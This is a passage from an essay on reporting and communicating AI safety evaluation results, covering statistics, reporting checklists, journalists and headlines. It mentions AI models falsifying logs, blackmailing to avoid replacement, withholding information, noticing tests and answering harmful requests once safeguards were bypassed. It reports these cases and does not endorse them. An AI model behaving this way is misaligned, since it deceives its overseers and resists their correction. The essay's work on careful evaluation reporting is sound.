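The source of variation can matter just as much. The invented Heron 2 tampered with records in 18 of 800 runs, or 2.25%, across eight scenarios. Suppose the rate was 12% in one scenario, 1% in six, and 0% in the last. If the only uncertainty comes from repeating runs, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, from √(0.0225 × 0.9775 ÷ 800). If the scenarios are a sample of those the researchers might have written, the eight rates are the data. Their standard deviation is 3.95 points, so the standard error is 3.95 ÷ √8,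 or 1.4 points.

Both uncertainty figures are correct, though the larger is nearly three times the smaller. The smaller applies only to claims about these eight scenarios. Researchers who print "2.25% ± 0.5" and then write about pressure in general should report the larger figure, which applies to scenarios of this kind.

### Whether reporting rules work

Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review that combined 50 evaluations of CONSORT, covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 items more completely than trials in other journals. This does not prove that endorsement caused the difference, because those journals may attract more careful researchers.

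Few trials follow the rule on reporting both relative and absolute effects. Rombach, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, reviewed 200 trial reports from January 2019. Of the 198 that analysed the main outcome, only 18 (9%) gave both effects, and 7 (4%) did so in the abstract. Another 75 (38%) gave only a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the treatments were equally good. According to Hall, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, reviews have found that between 8% and 20% of trials follow the rule.

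Rombach and colleagues say the figure is low partly because the rule is hard to follow, since most statistical methods used in trials produce either an absolute or a relative effect, not both. They suggest that reporting the event rate in each group, plus either effect, could be enough. The rule is easier for AI researchers to follow because their results are often simple counts. If they report 12 of 100 and 3 of 100, readers can calculate both the absolute and the relative difference.

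Rombach and colleagues also misreported one of their own results. They found that 55% of the trial reports gave at least one measure of the treatment's effect, but wrote in their discussion that fewer than half did.

Adherence to the full CONSORT checklist varies widely between studies. *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* found that 127 reports met an average of 52.4% of the items, with a range of 8.6% to 86.1%. Nearly all stated their objectives, but only 6.3% described the trial design adequately. The median was 83% for the 31 trials in *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis*. Of the 20 journals that published these trials, 15 told authors to follow CONSORT, and 8 asked them to upload the completed checklist or make it available to editors. Yet only three trial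 reports mentioned following the checklist, and only one included it.

For AI, the closest equivalent is an audit by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the 23 STREAM criteria. All three auditors had helped to write STREAM, and they invited the companies to dispute their judgements. At least one report met each of 16 criteria in full or in part, and no report met any of the other seven. No report included an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or the specific evidence that would have changed its conclusions.

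| Report | Most criteria met, at least in part, for any one test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

These scores are a baseline rather than a test of STREAM, because the companies published all three reports before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues also picked companies that disclosed more than most.

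A detail missing from a report can hide a danger. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, using a version in which the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, though it published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work, when the easier version may have been unable to show the difference.

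### Complete reports and correct readings

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to measure the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test or the conclusions. Larkfield could meet every criterion on page 200 of Heron 2's system card and still announce "under 3% of runs" on its website. A completed checklist also doesn't catch copying errors. Yu and colleagues, who wrote a careful checklist, swapped the results for violence and sexual content in the main text of their paper.

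Researchers can test whether people understand a summary by asking them. Before an announcement, Larkfield could show a draft to ten people outside the field and ask how often Heron 2 would falsify a log in ordinary work. The right answer is that the study did not measure this. Ten people are usually enough to catch a common misreading, but not a rare one. If a quarter of readers would get the answer wrong, the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. If only one reader in 20 would get it wrong, the chance is about 40%.

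### Speaking to journalists

Even a careful paper may reach the public through a ten-minute phone call with a journalist. Wilson offers advice for these conversations on mental vocabulary, unsustainable expectations and ethical failures. The advice draws on existing guides to science communication, but nobody has tested whether it makes news stories more accurate.

For mental vocabulary such as "learn", "think", "understand" and "hallucinate", Wilson recommends explaining what the word means in context, replacing it if a plainer word would be clearer, or describing the test behind the claim. Computer scientists have used "learn" for programs since 1959 without meaning that the programs think, but the public may not know that. Wilson's advice also suits "wants" and "schemes", which are riskier because they imply a motive.

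| Mental vocabulary | What the researchers observed |
|---|---|
| The model schemed. | The model withheld information that its task required. |
| The model wanted to survive. | The model threatened to reveal an affair unless the executive cancelled its replacement. |
| The model knew it was a test. | The model wrote that it was probably in a test. |

The warning is at least as strong in the plainer versions. The second is more alarming than the phrase it replaces, because a reader can see what the model did.

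Wilson also advises researchers not to correct every metaphor, since people talk even about lamps and umbrellas as if they had minds. A researcher can accept the shorthand and then explain the system's limits. Dismissive claims about AI need the same care. Wilson describes a 2025 paper as arguing that AI models cannot think because their accuracy collapses on complex tasks, and points out that human brains have limits on complexity too.

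Wilson recalls the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much. In 1973, a British report concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Wilson suggests mentioning successes that people now take for granted, such as spam filters and searchable scans of old books, to show that research takes time to mature. A missed date can discredit the rest of a warning, so safety researchers have a similar reason not to predict when a disaster will happen unless the evidence supports a date. Saying that AI will never manage some task is just as risky, since the next model may do it.

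The third heading concerns research or products that have harmed or deceived people. In one of Wilson's examples, researchers secretly posted a chatbot's arguments on a Reddit forum to study persuasion. Anyone asked about such a case should be ready to explain how the researchers could have reached the same goal properly, or why they should not have pursued it.

Interviewees also need an accurate answer short enough to give under pressure. When Congressman Krishnamoorthi pressed Jack Clark to confirm that Anthropic's models had let a man die, Clark dropped the word "sometimes" and said yes. He could have answered, "Yes, Claude Opus 4 did in about two thirds of runs of one invented scenario." That is still a yes, and a clip of it would include the model, the rate and the setting. One figure is probably enough, though. Wilson cites an observation that researchers put off public audiences when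 they use performance figures to describe work on explainable AI.

### One result as two headlines and a summary

Suppose Larkfield retrains Heron 2 and releases it as Heron 2.1. In October 2026, researchers run both versions through the same eight scenarios, with reasoning switched on.

| | Heron 2 | Heron 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Database job | 12 of 100 runs | 3 of 100 runs |
| Seven other scenarios | 6 of 700 runs | 9 of 700 runs |

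The headline "Heron AI is now four times more honest" would be misleading. The fourfold reduction is real, but it comes from one scenario, and "honest" describes a trait, while the result is a count of false logs. The multiple is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2-fold to 14-fold, or 2 to 17 percentage points in absolute terms. The headline "AI still falsifying records after safety fix" would be just as misleading in the other direction.

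An accurate headline would be "In one stress test, Heron 2.1 faked a log in 3% of runs, down from 12%". The summary could then read:

> Heron 2.1 clearly improved on Heron 2 in only one of eight stress tests, where it falsified a log in 3 of 100 runs, compared with 12 of 100 for Heron 2. In the other seven tests, Heron 2.1 tampered with records in 9 of 700 runs and Heron 2 in 6 of 700, a difference that chance could easily explain. Researchers ran the tests in October 2026 with reasoning switched on. They designed them to provoke cover-ups, so the rates do not show how often either model falsifies records in ordinary work.

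A newspaper could print any one of these sentences without the others. The first gives the best result but also states that it was the best of eight. Someone who saw only the second might think the retraining had achieved nothing, though the phrase "the other seven" is a sign that something is missing. The third gives no rates, but it would not mislead anyone.

An editor or chatbot could still turn "3 of 100 runs" into "3% of the time", but they would have to change the wording to do it, whereas Larkfield's original "under 3% of runs" was misleading as written.

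### Limits and corrections

Most papers have a limitations section, but it is often too vague to prevent any particular mistake. It is more useful to name the false conclusion that readers are likely to draw. In a section on what their audit does not do, Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", meaning that a paper that tested an old model may still have reached the right conclusion. That sentence is short enough to quote and counters the most likely misuse of their results.

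Their title works less well. It describes the paper as an audit of "capability misrepresentation", and a footnote explains that they mean a mismatch between claims and evidence and are not accusing anyone of bad faith. A journalist who copies the title will probably leave out the footnote, so "mismatch" would have been a safer word.

They are also unusually open about where they departed from their plan. They replaced the AI model they had planned to use to read the papers, and they carried on after the two human coders had agreed less often than the plan required. They discovered the low agreement late because an earlier calculation had given a higher figure. Readers can judge how much these departures matter, which they couldn't do if the paper described only the final method.

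Researchers should correct a published figure as clearly as they announced it. METR did this with its time horizons. A correction should give the old figure, the new one and any conclusion that changes. For the swapped results in the benchmark review, it could read: "We reversed two categories. Claude 3 Haiku would answer about 120 violent requests per 100,000 queries, not 1,150, and about 1,150 sexual requests, not 120." Anyone who had repeated the error could then see whether their conclusion still held.

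### Whether careful wording survives

Caveats get cut, especially when they stand in a separate sentence near the end. Researchers can instead build the condition into the claim, as in "in a scenario designed to provoke blackmail", so that an editor has to rewrite the sentence to remove it. The trial of British health press releases suggests that careful wording sometimes carries through to headlines.

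Careful wording can bury a real warning. If a report opens with six qualifications, readers may stop before they reach the danger, and a company that wants to play down the result could hide behind them. A hedge such as "This bridge may potentially raise some concerns" gives readers nothing to act on. Stating a condition makes the warning more useful, as in "This bridge fails under trucks heavier than 20 tonnes." GAO could likewise have written, "All four chatbots gave our investigators usable attack plans after the investigators got round their safeguards." That sentence is still alarming, and companies can see from it which weakness to fix.

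Researchers should state the strongest warning that the evidence supports, and put it first. Hedging a well-supported finding distorts it as much as overstating a weak one, so if they are confident that a model can do something dangerous, they should say so without "may", even if they don't know how often it will happen.

Authors and companies gain from attention, so they may ignore rules that make their results sound duller, though in health news, exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to get coverage. A company's incentives are stronger when the result affects sales. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. They also describe a subtler method, in which an AI developer publishes only the results of tests with safeguards on, so that a model seems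 less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. A voluntary checklist will not stop a company that intends to mislead, but it makes omissions easier for outsiders to spot.

### What journals, developers and newsrooms would have to do

Journals would have to check compliance, because the vasculitis trials show that requesting it in the instructions to authors achieves little. They could use an online form that blocks submission until the authors enter the exact model version, the test date and the count behind the main percentage. Editors could then check that the same details appear in the abstract, the part most people read. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest asking reviewers whether the configuration supports the conclusion. They also want research funders to pay for access to current models, since a reporting rule doesn't help a team that can afford to test only an old one.

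Developers would have to hold their announcements to the same standard as their system cards. Each figure in an announcement could link to the full set of results it came from, including the less flattering ones. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template because developers often write their reports under intense time pressure. To guard against selective reporting, a developer would also need to publish its list of tests in advance and explain any it later left out. An independent body could confirm the results of tests too sensitive to publish.

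Newsrooms would have to give the reporter a say in the headline, since a sub-editor who has not read the study is likely to leave out its conditions. Before publishing a percentage, an editor could ask what it is a percentage of, which model produced it and whether the researchers set out to provoke the behaviour. Corrections should cover headlines as well as articles, because many people read only the headline. The accurate Heron headline is 70 characters long, nearly twice the length of the misleading one, so on a small screen the 12% may have to move to the line below. "In one stress test" should stay in the headline, because without it the 3% looks like a rate for everyday work.
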